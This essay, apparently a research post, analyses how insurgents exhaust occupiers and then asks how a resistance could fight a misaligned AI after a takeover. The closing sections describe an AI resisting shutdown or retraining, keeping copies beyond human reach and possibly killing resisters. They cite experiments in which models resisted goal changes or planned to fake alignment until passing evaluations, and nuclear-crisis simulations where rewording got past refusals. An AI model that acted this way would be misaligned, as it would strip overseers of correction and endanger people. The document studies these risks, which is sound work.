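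Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) also note that Downes found several counterinsurgency campaigns in which the winning side had victimised civilians. The violence may not have caused these victories, since a government can commit atrocities but win because it is strong. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* says that no theory yet explains when the coercive effects of such violence outweigh the counterproductive ones. It also argues that governments use indiscriminate violence too often for it to be merely a mistake. I would not infer that such violence usually works, because governments also turn to it when everything else has failed.

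That is roughly what Downes found in wars between states. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* argues that states target civilians because they are desperate to win a long war of attrition and save their own soldiers, or because they want to annex the land. In *Restraint or Propellant*, Downes (2007) found that democracies in such wars killed about as many civilians as autocracies, and perhaps more. Pischedda also cites work by Benjamin Valentino and colleagues on wars since 1945, which found that guerrilla warfare was the best predictor of mass killing by governments. The risk rose when the guerrillas posed a greater threat and had more civilian support.

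A long war may weaken an occupier's restraint as well as its will to fight, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to outlast it.

Atrocities can still lead to the occupier's defeat later by drawing in another country. Ottoman massacres in Bulgaria in 1876 helped bring Russia into the conflict the next year, and Russia won. In 1971 Pakistan's army tried to crush a revolt in what is now Bangladesh through killings that Military Strategy Magazine counts among the worst genocides in history. Millions of refugees fled to India, which invaded and defeated the Pakistani army in two weeks.

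Even the Boers recovered politically. Britain had promised them eventual self-government in the peace treaty, and in 1910 Louis Botha, a former Boer general, became the first prime minister of a united South Africa. Black South Africans, who had also died in the camps, gained almost nothing.

### Occupiers who need no co-operation

Patricia Sullivan explains the outcomes of these wars by what the strong side is trying to achieve. An army can achieve some aims by force alone. In 1991 the United States and its allies wanted Iraqi troops out of Kuwait and could drive them out whether or not Iraq agreed. Other aims require people to change their behaviour. The Soviet Union wanted Afghans to obey a communist government, and killing those who refused did not make the rest obey.

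Sullivan places war aims on a scale between these extremes. A strong state can estimate fairly well what it will take to destroy an army, but it is much harder to estimate how much suffering people will accept before they comply. A state that seeks compliance is therefore more likely to start a war that turns out to require more than the aim is worth, which gives it a reason to quit even though it could go on fighting. This account combines Rosen's cost tolerance with an explanation of why strong states misjudge it.

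According to the University of Georgia's *Power play*, Sullivan tested this on all 122 wars and military interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. Her model also accounted for whether the opponent was a state, a guerrilla movement or a terrorist group, and whether either side had an ally. It gave the Soviet Union a 7% chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93% chance in the 1991 Gulf War.

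The model was right in 80% of the conflicts. That is good, but always guessing the more common of two outcomes would be right at least half the time. Still, the Scholars Strategy Network reports much higher success rates for aims achievable by force than for aims that need compliance.

An occupier's aims can also change during a war. The United States quickly overthrew the Taliban and then spent almost twenty years trying to get Afghans to support a different government. A change like that can help insurgents, because a conqueror who wants taxes, workers or a functioning state needs people to keep cooperating.

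Some conquerors wanted little except land. Arreguín-Toft's list includes 11 wars between the United States and Native American peoples, of which the United States won nine. One of the two exceptions ended in 1868, when the army abandoned its forts along a trail through Lakota hunting grounds. Within a decade the United States had fought the Lakota again and taken the Black Hills, where prospectors had found gold. The settlers wanted the Lakota gone, so the Lakota could gain little by refusing to co-operate.

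*Civilized Barbarism* argues that settlers' competition for land and labour can become "eliminationist". South Africa's rulers needed black workers and eventually had to bargain with them. People have much less to bargain with when settlers value their land but not their labour.

### Resistance that ends too soon

In October 1956 Hungarians rose against their communist government and the Soviet troops supporting it. Soviet leaders decided on 30 October to withdraw their troops, but changed their minds the next day. A much larger Soviet force attacked on 4 November and crushed most of the armed resistance within about a week, although strikes continued for longer. About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died.

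The Soviet army lost soldiers much faster in Hungary than in Afghanistan, where it lost about 1,500 a year by the official count. At the Hungarian rate, it would have lost more than 10,000 a year. But the fighting ended before Soviet leaders had to decide whether to accept such losses. The Hungarians fought mainly in cities, without a foreign army to help them or a sanctuary from which to continue the war. About 200,000 people fled the country, most to neutral Austria, which gave them refuge but did not serve as a base for fighting.

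Czechoslovakia's communist leaders had been relaxing censorship and promising reform when Soviet-led forces invaded in August 1968. The Czechoslovak army did not fight. Civilians took down road signs, ran secret radio stations and argued with the soldiers, and at first the invaders could not find enough politicians willing to form a new government. But the invaders had taken the country's leaders to Moscow, and within a week nearly all of them had signed an agreement accepting the troops. Alexander Dubček, the party leader, lost his post the following April.

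The civilians had found something the Soviet Union needed from them, but the Soviets held their leaders. The FLN and the Taliban had leaders abroad who could refuse a bad settlement and continue the war.

Mack also attributes the Soviet victories to how much Moscow cared about these countries. Czechoslovakia processed Soviet raw materials and formed a corridor from western Europe to the Soviet border. Soviet leaders feared that demands for national independence would spread to their other allies and eventually to the Soviet Union itself. With only two cases, we can't separate the effect of high stakes from that of a quick victory. But the leaders' hesitation over Hungary suggests that the stakes alone did not decide what they would do, and that a longer or harder fight might have given the doubters another chance to argue their case.

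### What the occupier has to be like

These requirements are matters of degree, and a strong point on one can make up for a weak point on another. South Africa's whites had no metropole, but they depended so heavily on black labour that they gave way. An occupier is vulnerable to exhaustion to the extent that:

1. **It can survive losing.** It has somewhere to go, or can accept a settlement without expecting its own destruction.
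2. **It has other uses for what the war consumes.** De Gaulle wanted to turn to Europe, and Gorbachev wanted an arms treaty.
3. **The costs reach people who can stop the war.** These may be voters, a few leaders, or soldiers prepared to overthrow them.
4. **It needs something the population can withhold.** This may be obedience, labour or information. An occupier that wants empty land needs none of them.
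5. **Something limits its violence.** Morality, public opinion or fear of foreign intervention may stop it from destroying or imprisoning the population that supports the insurgents.
6. **It cannot win quickly.** The resistance, including leaders able to reject a bad settlement, has to last until the costs build up.
7. **It can come to believe that more fighting is not worth it.** Its leaders must be able to recognise failure and act on it, as the Soviet leaders eventually did in Afghanistan.

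## What changes when the occupying forces are cheap machines?

Insurgents who kill an occupier's soldiers may weaken support for the war at home, while destroying its machines mostly costs it money. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) describes two American losses over Bosnia in 1995 that show the difference. Scott O'Grady, a pilot, was shot down and evaded capture for six days before his rescue, and the episode became a major news story. The loss that August of a Predator, a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft, drew much less public attention.

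But money can run out too, so insurgents might be able to win by destroying machines faster than an occupier can afford to lose them.

### How much damage is enough?

The cost-exchange ratio is the value of what an attack destroys divided by what the attack cost. If insurgents spend $500 on a bomb that wrecks a $20,000 patrol robot, the ratio is 40 to 1. That sounds ruinous for the occupier, but it leaves out how much each side has to spend. Attacks use up the occupier's budget only if

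cost-exchange ratio > occupier's budget ÷ insurgents' budget

Suppose the insurgents can spend $1 billion a year, which is generous, and every attack succeeds. They do $40 billion of damage. If the occupier controls an economy that produces $10 trillion a year, it loses 0.4% of its output, and the attacks would have to be 250 times as efficient to consume all of it. Real attacks often fail. If only one in five works, the insurgents spend $2,500 for each robot they destroy and do $8 of damage per dollar spent instead of $40.

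But the budget in the formula should be what the occupier is willing to spend on the war, which may be far less than everything it has. If this occupier would leave rather than lose more than $30 billion a year, $40 billion of damage is enough to drive it out. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan when it was spending only about 5% of its announced military budget on the war. So a ratio of 40 to 1 could defeat an occupier fighting a limited war, but it would have little effect on one willing to spend everything it has.

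### Replacing the losses

An occupier can also run out of machines before it runs out of money. To keep its force at full strength, it needs

robots built per year ≥ robots lost per year

In the example, the insurgents destroy two million robots a year in two million attacks. Suppose the occupier starts with ten million robots. If its factories build three million a year, its force grows by a million a year. If they build only one million, the force shrinks by a million a year and is gone after ten years, even though the occupier could easily afford the losses. The occupier could build more factories, but that takes time.

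Insurgents might therefore do better to attack production. Robots need chips, batteries, motors and magnets, and some of these parts may come from only a few plants. Suppose a $500,000 sabotage operation closes the only source of one part for long enough to stop a million robots, worth $20 billion, from being built. Each dollar spent would then prevent $40,000 worth of production. The insurgents couldn't spend their whole billion this well, because the occupier has few such plants and would start to guard them, stockpile parts or find a second supplier. Still, a few successes could push robot production below losses for a while.

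This only works if the insurgents can reach the plants that build the robots. An occupier that builds them at home has the same protection France had in Algeria.

If people mine the occupier's metals, run its power stations and repair its robots, they could also stop production by striking, as black South Africans did. In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Gartzke (2019) considers the possibility that robots will staff the robot factories, which would take away that leverage. He also expects the outcome of wars between machine armies to depend on industrial capacity, since destroying an enemy's robots achieves little if the enemy can build more.

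### Cheap weapons in recent wars

The war in Ukraine shows that a favorable cost ratio can do little to decide a war. A small front-line drone costs around $500 and can destroy a tank worth several million dollars. Many drones miss or lose their signal, but even if it takes twenty to destroy one tank, the tank costs hundreds of times more than the drones. Yet Russia has lost thousands of tanks and kept fighting.

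Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, by one widely quoted estimate from 2023, and has kept fighting by replacing them. Its government said the country made over two million drones in 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that more expensive weapons could do everything these drones do (CNAS, 2024), but armies can stockpile cheap drones in much larger numbers.

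Ukraine had more decisive results at sea. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats, sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions, and basically neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet. That cost ratio of roughly 10 to 1 is much worse than drones achieve against tanks. But Russia couldn't replace the ships quickly, because warships take years to build and Turkey had closed the straits into the Black Sea to Russian reinforcements. The difficulty of replacing ships explains this result better than the cost ratio does.

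Cheap weapons can also be expensive for a defender to shoot down. From late 2023 the Houthis, a movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea. American warships used missiles that cost about $2 million each to destroy many Houthi drones, which cost at most tens of thousands of dollars each. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reported that the United States spent billions of dollars on interceptors in the early days of the 2026 war with Iran.

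These comparisons make the defence look worse than it is, because a $2 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $2 billion ship. The United States could also afford the bill, since even $10 billion would be about 1% of its annual defence budget. A shortage of interceptors was a bigger danger, because American factories were making only several hundred of the newest Patriot missiles a year in 2025.

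The Middle East Institute's *America is fighting the wrong drone war* concludes that cheap drones strain defences and budgets but do not win wars outright. Iran probably did more damage by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. This raised the price of petrol, as Feffer (2026) points out in an opinion column, *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*. Iran didn't have to destroy much to do that, because so much of the world's oil passes through one narrow channel. An insurgent seeking a ratio in the thousands would need a similar bottleneck.

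### Do cheap drones favour insurgents?

Scharre thinks cheap weapons help smaller groups relatively more. Poor armies often lacked the ability to strike precisely from a distance, which rich armies already had. Israel and Ukraine have hidden small drones deep inside enemy territory and launched them from there. War on the Rocks reports that Israel's drones disabled air defences and missile launchers in Iran. Insurgents might find this easier than a foreign state does, because they already live among their targets.

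National intelligence services carried out both of those attacks, however. Doctor and Walsh (2021) found in *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use* that drones had made militant groups more effective on the battlefield but had not transformed insurgency. These groups mostly used drones to support what they were already doing, and seldom to force a government into concessions.

States can also buy or build far more drones than insurgents can. The Cipher Brief reports that China has a programme to field a million tactical drones, and that the United States bought about 50,000 in 2025 and plans another 200,000 by 2027. Insurgents depend on motors, batteries and chips from factories they don't control. They can buy these parts fairly easily while there are many independent sellers, but would struggle if the occupier controlled the factories and ports.

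### Can machines occupy a country?

No army has yet controlled a hostile population mainly with robots. Scharre said in 2025 that most front-line drones in Ukraine still had human operators and did not work together. Larger drones need more people. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021) reports that the US Air Force needed 210 people, including pilots, intelligence analysts and lawyers, to run a patrol of four large armed Reaper drones around the clock.

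Besides watching and shooting, an occupying force has to search houses, staff checkpoints, guard prisoners and persuade people to inform on their neighbours. Ground robots in Ukraine have mainly carried supplies, laid mines and evacuated the wounded. General-purpose robots are improving, but nobody has shown that they can do a soldier's or police officer's whole job in a crowded, hostile city.

If machines can eventually do the work of occupying troops, occupation could become much more common. Gartzke argues that European colonialism ended partly because the labour it required was so expensive, and that earlier military technology did little to reduce that cost: "Heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control." Cheap ground robots could take over routine patrols from soldiers. He notes that Israel already used remotely controlled systems to patrol its borders.

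It is harder to predict whether robots would be good at finding insurgents. Lyall and Wilson found that mechanised armies did badly because their soldiers had too little contact with local people. Robots might have the same problem, or they might collect so much information from cameras and phones that contact would matter less. That information would also make selective violence easier.

### Does cheap force show staying power?

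Cheap machines could produce the tenfold saving that let the occupier in the war of attrition example endure for 100 years instead of 10. To outlast it, the insurgents, who can endure for 30 years, would have to more than triple its yearly cost, from 0.2 back to above 0.67 (its prize of 20 ÷ 30 years). Alternatively, they could cut their own losses from 3 a year to less than 0.9, but that would be difficult if the machines were effective.

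The political scientist Amy Zegart makes a similar argument about threats. Deterrence theorists had long held that threats are most believable when they require a sacrifice, because someone who is bluffing won't make one. During the Cold War, for example, the United States kept thousands of troops in West Germany partly so that a Soviet invasion would kill Americans and draw their country into the war.

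In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, Zegart (2014) objects that a costly step shows that a country is willing to start a war, but not that it is willing to keep fighting. Everyone knows that a democracy may tire of losing soldiers, but its threat to send drones every day for years is believable because it would spend little money and lose few soldiers. By her figures, a Reaper cost about $12 million, while keeping one American service member in Afghanistan cost $2.1 million a year. In an article quoted in Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015), she wrote that future drones "won't have families or come back in coffins".

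Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at American military colleges. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she concluded that costly threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed. The survey is useful because it questioned experienced officers rather than undergraduates, but a guerrilla commander deciding whether to surrender has far more at stake than an officer answering a survey. Her argument also concerns advanced drones that were still in development, used against an enemy that has none.

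The American drone campaign in Pakistan gives her some support. Walsh and Schulzke cite a count of about 421 strikes there after 2004. A Republican president began the campaign, a Democrat greatly expanded it, and Congress hardly objected under either. The militants had almost no way to hurt the people operating the drones. Strikes became less frequent after 2010, partly because the United States tightened its rules as criticism of civilian deaths grew in Pakistan.

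Staying power did not get the United States everything it wanted, though. The Afghan Taliban kept fighting and eventually won. A 2021 article by Grieco and Hutto, summarised in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), argues that armed drones are poor tools for coercing terrorists. One reason is that coercion needs assurance as well as a threat. People have little reason to comply if they think a drone may kill them anyway.

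Gartzke concludes nearly the opposite of Zegart. He argues that a government that risks only machines reveals very little about how much it wants to win. It may have entered the war only because it expected to lose little, in which case a modest loss of life could persuade it to leave. His example is Somalia, where the United States decided to withdraw after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993.

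Zegart and Gartzke can both be right, because she mainly describes the occupier's yearly cost and he describes the value of its prize. Cheap machines may tempt a government into a war over a prize it values at 2 instead of 20. At a cost of 0.2 a year, it will endure for 10 years, as long as the original occupier with its expensive army. Machines make an occupier more patient only if the stakes are as high as they would have been without machines.

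Insurgents would struggle to distinguish these two kinds of occupier, because both send machines and both can replace them. Gartzke therefore expects automated wars to be more frequent, longer and less decisive. His argument is theoretical, because he had no war without human combatants to study. But it fits the model well, since a side that loses little in each year of fighting doesn't show much determination by lasting another year.

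### Voters who would rather pay in money

Jonathan Caverley, also a political scientist, argues that voters deliberately choose this kind of war. In most countries the median voter, who earns more than half the population and less than the other half, has a below-average income. Suppose she earns $60,000, the average income is $90,000, and a war costs everyone 1% of their income. She pays $600, while someone with an average income pays $900. If the war needs conscripts instead, her lower income doesn't reduce her family's share of the burden.

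She therefore has reason to support replacing soldiers with expensive equipment, even when the equipment is less likely to win. Caverley (2009), in *The Myth of Military Myopia*, uses this to explain why the United States relied so heavily on firepower in Vietnam, even though it is poorly suited to fighting insurgents. Other historians blame the army's habits, but Caverley blames moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else pays for them.

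Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* finds the same pattern in Algeria. Between the end of 1955 and 1957, the number of French troops there grew two and a half times, but spending on the war grew nearly eightfold. In September 1957, 51% of French respondents named the war the country's most important problem, but only 9% named it the most important for themselves and their families.

Some of the other evidence does not fit the theory well. French respondents objected to higher taxes for the war as often as to sending conscripts. In a 1967 American poll that Caverley cites, people who felt that Vietnam had affected their lives mentioned inflation (32%) more often than casualties (25%). But when pollsters asked what troubled people most about the war, 31% mentioned casualties or killing and only 7% its rising cost. Vietnam was also a poor test of war without casualties because American losses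 were still heavy, as Caverley (2014) acknowledges in *Conclusion*.

Caverley's theory is partly encouraging for insurgents. An occupier that uses the wrong weapons to save its soldiers' lives is less likely to defeat them. But its voters have less reason to demand an end to the war, so it may keep fighting badly for a very long time.

Walsh and Schulzke tested how much drones change public opinion. In one experiment, 1,000 American adults repeatedly chose between two planned attacks, which varied randomly in weapon, target, purpose, chance of success, risk to civilians and reaction abroad. People preferred drones to ground troops, but a good chance of success or a high risk to civilians affected their choices more. They showed no clear preference between drones and crewed aircraft, presumably because Americans were used to enemies who seldom shot down their planes.

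In a second experiment, people read about a planned attack on al-Qaeda in Yemen. The odds of giving the strongest possible support were 28% lower if the plan used ground troops instead of drones. Those who read about drones expected fewer American casualties, but they did not think the attack was more likely to succeed or less likely to kill civilians. This is good evidence that people like drones because they protect soldiers. The effect was modest, though, and the researchers doubted it would greatly change how often the United States goes to war.

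Precise weapons may also make civilian deaths more politically damaging. In another of their experiments, people expressed more regret over civilian deaths if they had read that the weapon was accurate, even though the outcome was the same. An occupier that loses no soldiers and boasts about its precision may therefore face more criticism for each civilian it kills.

All of these experiments were about single attacks, mostly on terrorists or insurgents, so they can't show whether voters would support a robot occupation for twenty years. I suspect many would stop thinking about it, as many Americans did with the war in Afghanistan in its last years, when few American soldiers were dying.

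### Attacking the people behind the machines

Gartzke predicts that insurgents will stop attacking the machines. If the occupier replaces every robot they destroy, they have to find a target it values more. He expects them to use bombing and terrorism against the occupier's leaders, supply lines, allies and, above all, civilians. With soldiers removed from the battlefield, he argues, civilians are the main people the weak side can threaten.

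But terrorism could easily fail. Mack thought occupiers become politically divided because their survival is not at stake. Attacks on their cities could convince people that it is. After the 11 September attacks, Americans overwhelmingly supported invading Afghanistan. An occupier might also respond with far more violence, and machines would make that violence cheaper.

The occupier has a similar incentive to attack civilians. A population whose army or robots have lost can still refuse to obey, and if destroying equipment does not change people's minds, Gartzke expects the winner to start hurting them. He also suggests, calling the idea highly speculative, that machines could weaken democracy in the occupier's own country. Rulers have shared power partly because they needed ordinary people's labour and found it expensive to coerce them, and machines that make coercion cheap abroad would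 also make it cheap at home.

Every occupier in this research still has people running its machines, and insurgents can try to frighten, persuade or kill those people. An AI that ran its own machines might have no such people.

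## What could take the place of political will in a misaligned AI?

Political will consists of simpler parts, and a misaligned AI might have some of them even without voters or a Politburo. An occupier compares what it stands to gain with what it loses by fighting, and it has other uses for the same resources. Several people share the decision and can disagree about it. The government relies on soldiers, workers and taxpayers who can refuse. Most governments are somewhat reluctant to kill civilians, or at least to be seen killing them. A human resistance could target any of these parts that an AI shared.

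### Would an AI have anything at stake?

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that AI has "literally no skin in the game", while people are prepared to kill and die. Lindsay accepts that machines can watch a battlefield, fill in missing data and fire weapons, but thinks people must still decide what the fighting is for and what it is worth, just as they did in the Bronze Age. On this view, war remains a costly form of bargaining between people. If Lindsay is right, nothing needs to take the place of political will, because there will be people behind any war fought with AI, and a resistance can try to wear them out.

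But whether a machine cares about a war is a different question from whether anyone can exhaust it. A chess program feels nothing about its queen, but it won't trade it for a pawn. An AI that acts to bring about some results rather than others, and gives things up to get them, has something that works like a stake in the outcome. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) similarly base their analysis on how AIs behave and set aside whether they are conscious. They also cite safety tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

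Lindsay put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that outdoes people at every kind of thinking, at about zero even by 2041. That estimate is much harder to believe after another year of progress. An AI with no preferences would also have no reason to take over, so a resistance would be fighting an AI that had some.

An AI that seized power because it wanted computers for some enormous calculation would be fighting a limited war, because ruling hostile cities would not be part of its goal. A settlement that left it the computers might suit it better than a long occupation.

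But people could still shut the AI down or reprogram it, which would prevent it from achieving almost any goal, and they might also build a rival AI. An AI that sees people as a lasting threat of this kind has as much at stake as a country fighting a total war, whatever it originally wanted.

A misaligned AI could reduce the threat people pose to it by keeping copies of itself where they can't reach them. It would then have less to lose by giving up any one territory, much as France could give up Algeria. But an AI that secure might also use very few of its resources on the occupation.

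An AI would have its own version of Mack's "guns or butter" debate, because any chips it used to monitor a rebellious population would be unavailable for other work. This burden could shrink quickly. If an occupation takes 5% of an AI's output and the output doubles every year, the same occupation takes less than 0.2% after five years. Wanting the resources back also wouldn't necessarily make the AI withdraw, since it could end the occupation either by making peace or by killing the people it was guarding against.

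### When both sides would do better to settle

Political scientists often explain wars with the bargaining model, which starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies it to AIs with roughly human-level power. Two sides are competing for resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed:

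value of fighting = chance of winning × (1 − share destroyed)

If each side has a 50% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of the resources, each side can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources by fighting. An equal split gives each side 0.5, so both should prefer it.

A weak side can gain from bargaining even if it has almost no chance of winning. Suppose people have a 1% chance of beating an AI, and a war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. Fighting is then worth 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79 to the AI, so it should accept any deal that gives it more than that, and people could in principle get up to 0.21. Their leverage comes almost entirely from the damage the war would do. If the war would destroy only 1% of the resources, they could get at most about 0.02. A resistance would therefore have less to bargain over if the AI fought with cheap machines, unless it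 could find something expensive to damage.

Wars still happen, and Goldstein thinks their usual causes would be especially strong between people and AIs. One cause is hidden information. If both sides believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no division of the resources can give both that much.

People would struggle to estimate an AI's chances because test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, people have never fought a war against an AI, and nobody can read an AI's plans from its internal workings. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, since many assume that AIs will always be docile. Both sides would have reasons to bluff. Fighting would gradually show who was right, but that could take years.

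The other reason is that neither side may be able to trust the other's promises. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning today but will have a 90% chance next year. A deal today could give people half the resources, but next year fighting would be worth 72% of the resources to the AI, so it could demand a new deal that left people with at most 28%. People who foresaw this might attack while they still had an even chance. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. Goldstein argues that AI makes the problem worse because its abilities may jump suddenly or it may improve itself.

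Some concessions directly shift power to the other side, such as an AI accepting an off-switch or people letting an AI improve itself. After a takeover, people's promises might be the ones in doubt. A settlement that gave them back their factories and computers would also let them build a rival AI, so the occupying AI would have a reason to refuse, however much it had lost in the fighting.

Goldstein worries about how such a war would be fought too. He uses "total war" for fighting that aims to disable the enemy completely, whereas Mack's term is about what a side could lose. The choice between restraint and all-out fighting looks like this:

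| | People hold back | People fight all-out |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | 0.4 each | AI 0, people 0.3 |
| **AI fights all-out** | AI 0.3, people 0 | 0.1 each |

Mutual restraint is best for both sides, but with these numbers a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies often achieve mutual restraint through obvious limits that apply to both. For example, each can spare the other's cities and hope for the same in return. An AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

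Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry artificially, by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. The list might deter an AI that had only a few clusters, but it would do little against one with copies everywhere.

### Making deals with a misaligned AI

Salib and Goldstein propose a deal that could begin before any takeover. They imagine a misaligned AI and its human owners each deciding whether to permanently disable the other side or leave it alone.

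| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000), so both attack and both end up worse off than if they had left each other alone. Salib and Goldstein choose these illustrative numbers to represent a situation in which striking first is an advantage and current law lets owners delete an AI whenever they like.

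A law against deleting AIs might help a little. Suppose it guarantees an obedient AI 1,500 and leaves its owners 3,500. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and the owners prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law could work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and its owners more than 3,000, for a total of more than 4,000.

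Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, both will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than either could have seized by attacking. They can then keep trading, whereas an attack produces a gain only once.

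They ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discounting is very mild. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking still yields more. This doesn't refute the proposal, because with millions of trades a day the discount on each might be tiny. But the gains from trade would have to be large compared with the gains from conquest, and nobody knows whether they would be.

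Trade does not remove the need for trust either. A side that trades with an attacker still gets 0, so if each expects the other to attack, both will. Suppose all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side. Then a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough.

Each side has good reasons to doubt the other. People could repeal an AI's rights once it had given them what they wanted. The AI could trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small contracts, because a court can still enforce payment of an unpaid bill.

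The proposal would be harder to apply after a takeover, because the AI would control the courts. A resistance could still offer to stop its sabotage in return for land or self-government, but it would have to enforce the agreement itself, by staying able to resume the sabotage. The AI would see that ability as a threat and might demand that people give it up before it agreed. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein also mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over. Such a system would give an AI less to gain from a takeover, but only if the AI could not find and disable it first.

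Both models also assume that people could plausibly hurt the AI. Goldstein says that a model of strategic conflict does not apply to people stepping on anthills.

### One occupier or many?

Mack expected a limited war to divide the occupier's country. An AI might consist of millions of copies with identical goals, and Salib and Goldstein think copies able to coordinate would behave as a single decision-maker. Such an AI would have no peace party for a resistance to encourage and no rival leader waiting to take over.

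But the copies might diverge if they learned from different work, and several companies' AIs might join a takeover but want different things afterwards. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in different ways, so that they would find it harder to act together. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty that can't co-ordinate.

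AIs may also be better than people at settling their own disputes. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make binding commitments to each other that people can't. Two AIs with different goals could then agree on how to divide the world and keep to that agreement, while people would have no such guarantee from either.

A disagreement between AIs would help a resistance only if the side that wanted peace could stop the war. It might instead lead to a war between the AIs, with people caught in the middle.

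### People who can refuse

An AI that took over before robots could run the economy would depend on human workers, who could strike, and might also need human police or soldiers. Its war effort would then depend partly on these people's will to keep working or fighting, and some might desert if they thought the AI was losing. Lindsay makes the related point that today's military AI depends on land, labour and capital as well as software.

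An AI could keep its workers by paying them well, threatening their families or hiding whom they were working for. Many people would probably keep a power station running to supply a hospital, even if it also supplied the AI. Mao advised the weak side to gain time, but a resistance against an AI might have to use its leverage before robots took over the work.

Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic about how long human work would stay useful. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might gain by leaving some jobs to them and spending its own time on more valuable work. Economists call this comparative advantage. It is a good reason to expect some trade, but it gives workers much less power than South Africa's miners had, because an AI that saves a little time by employing people can do without them if they strike.

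### Would it hold back from killing?

A misaligned AI might avoid mass killing because it still needed people, or because it had kept some of the aversion to harm that its developers tried to teach it. But it could also have learned only to appear harmless, and the easiest way for it to end a resistance might be to kill everyone who could join.

Experiments with current models offer some evidence about persistence and restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, they could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield.

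The models did show some restraint. GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Against other models, it lost all four games that had no deadline, mostly because it was too cautious. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight, although it still tried to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and the other two got there because the game randomly made GPT-5.2's move more extreme to simulate accidents.

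In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory each turn, and a big enough lead won outright. A concession therefore brought a player closer to losing and served no other goal, so this result is weaker evidence of an opponent that never gives up than it first appears. De Gaulle had goals besides keeping Algeria, which made it easier for him to leave.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint with a different method. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. Some questions added that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option.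 When that option was a large, strategic strike, three of the models became noticeably more likely to choose a nuclear threat or strike, by four to eight percentage points.

The models also proposed compromises when the format allowed it. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option to some of the questions. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed co-operating on certain conditions.

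The same model often gave different answers to the same question, and all five attempts agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. This inconsistency might not lead to conflict between copies of an AI, because copies that differ only by chance could take a vote and follow the result.

Small changes in presentation also affected how models responded. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the question was a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of that research, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

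The experiments are weak evidence about a future adversary because the models were playing assigned roles. For instance, when Jensen and colleagues made China the decision-maker, a quarter of the answers in the follow-up test cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An AI fighting for its own goals might be much more stubborn than these models, or much more willing to trade.

A misaligned AI might also hide its intentions during tests. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic trained a model to have unwanted goals. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations.

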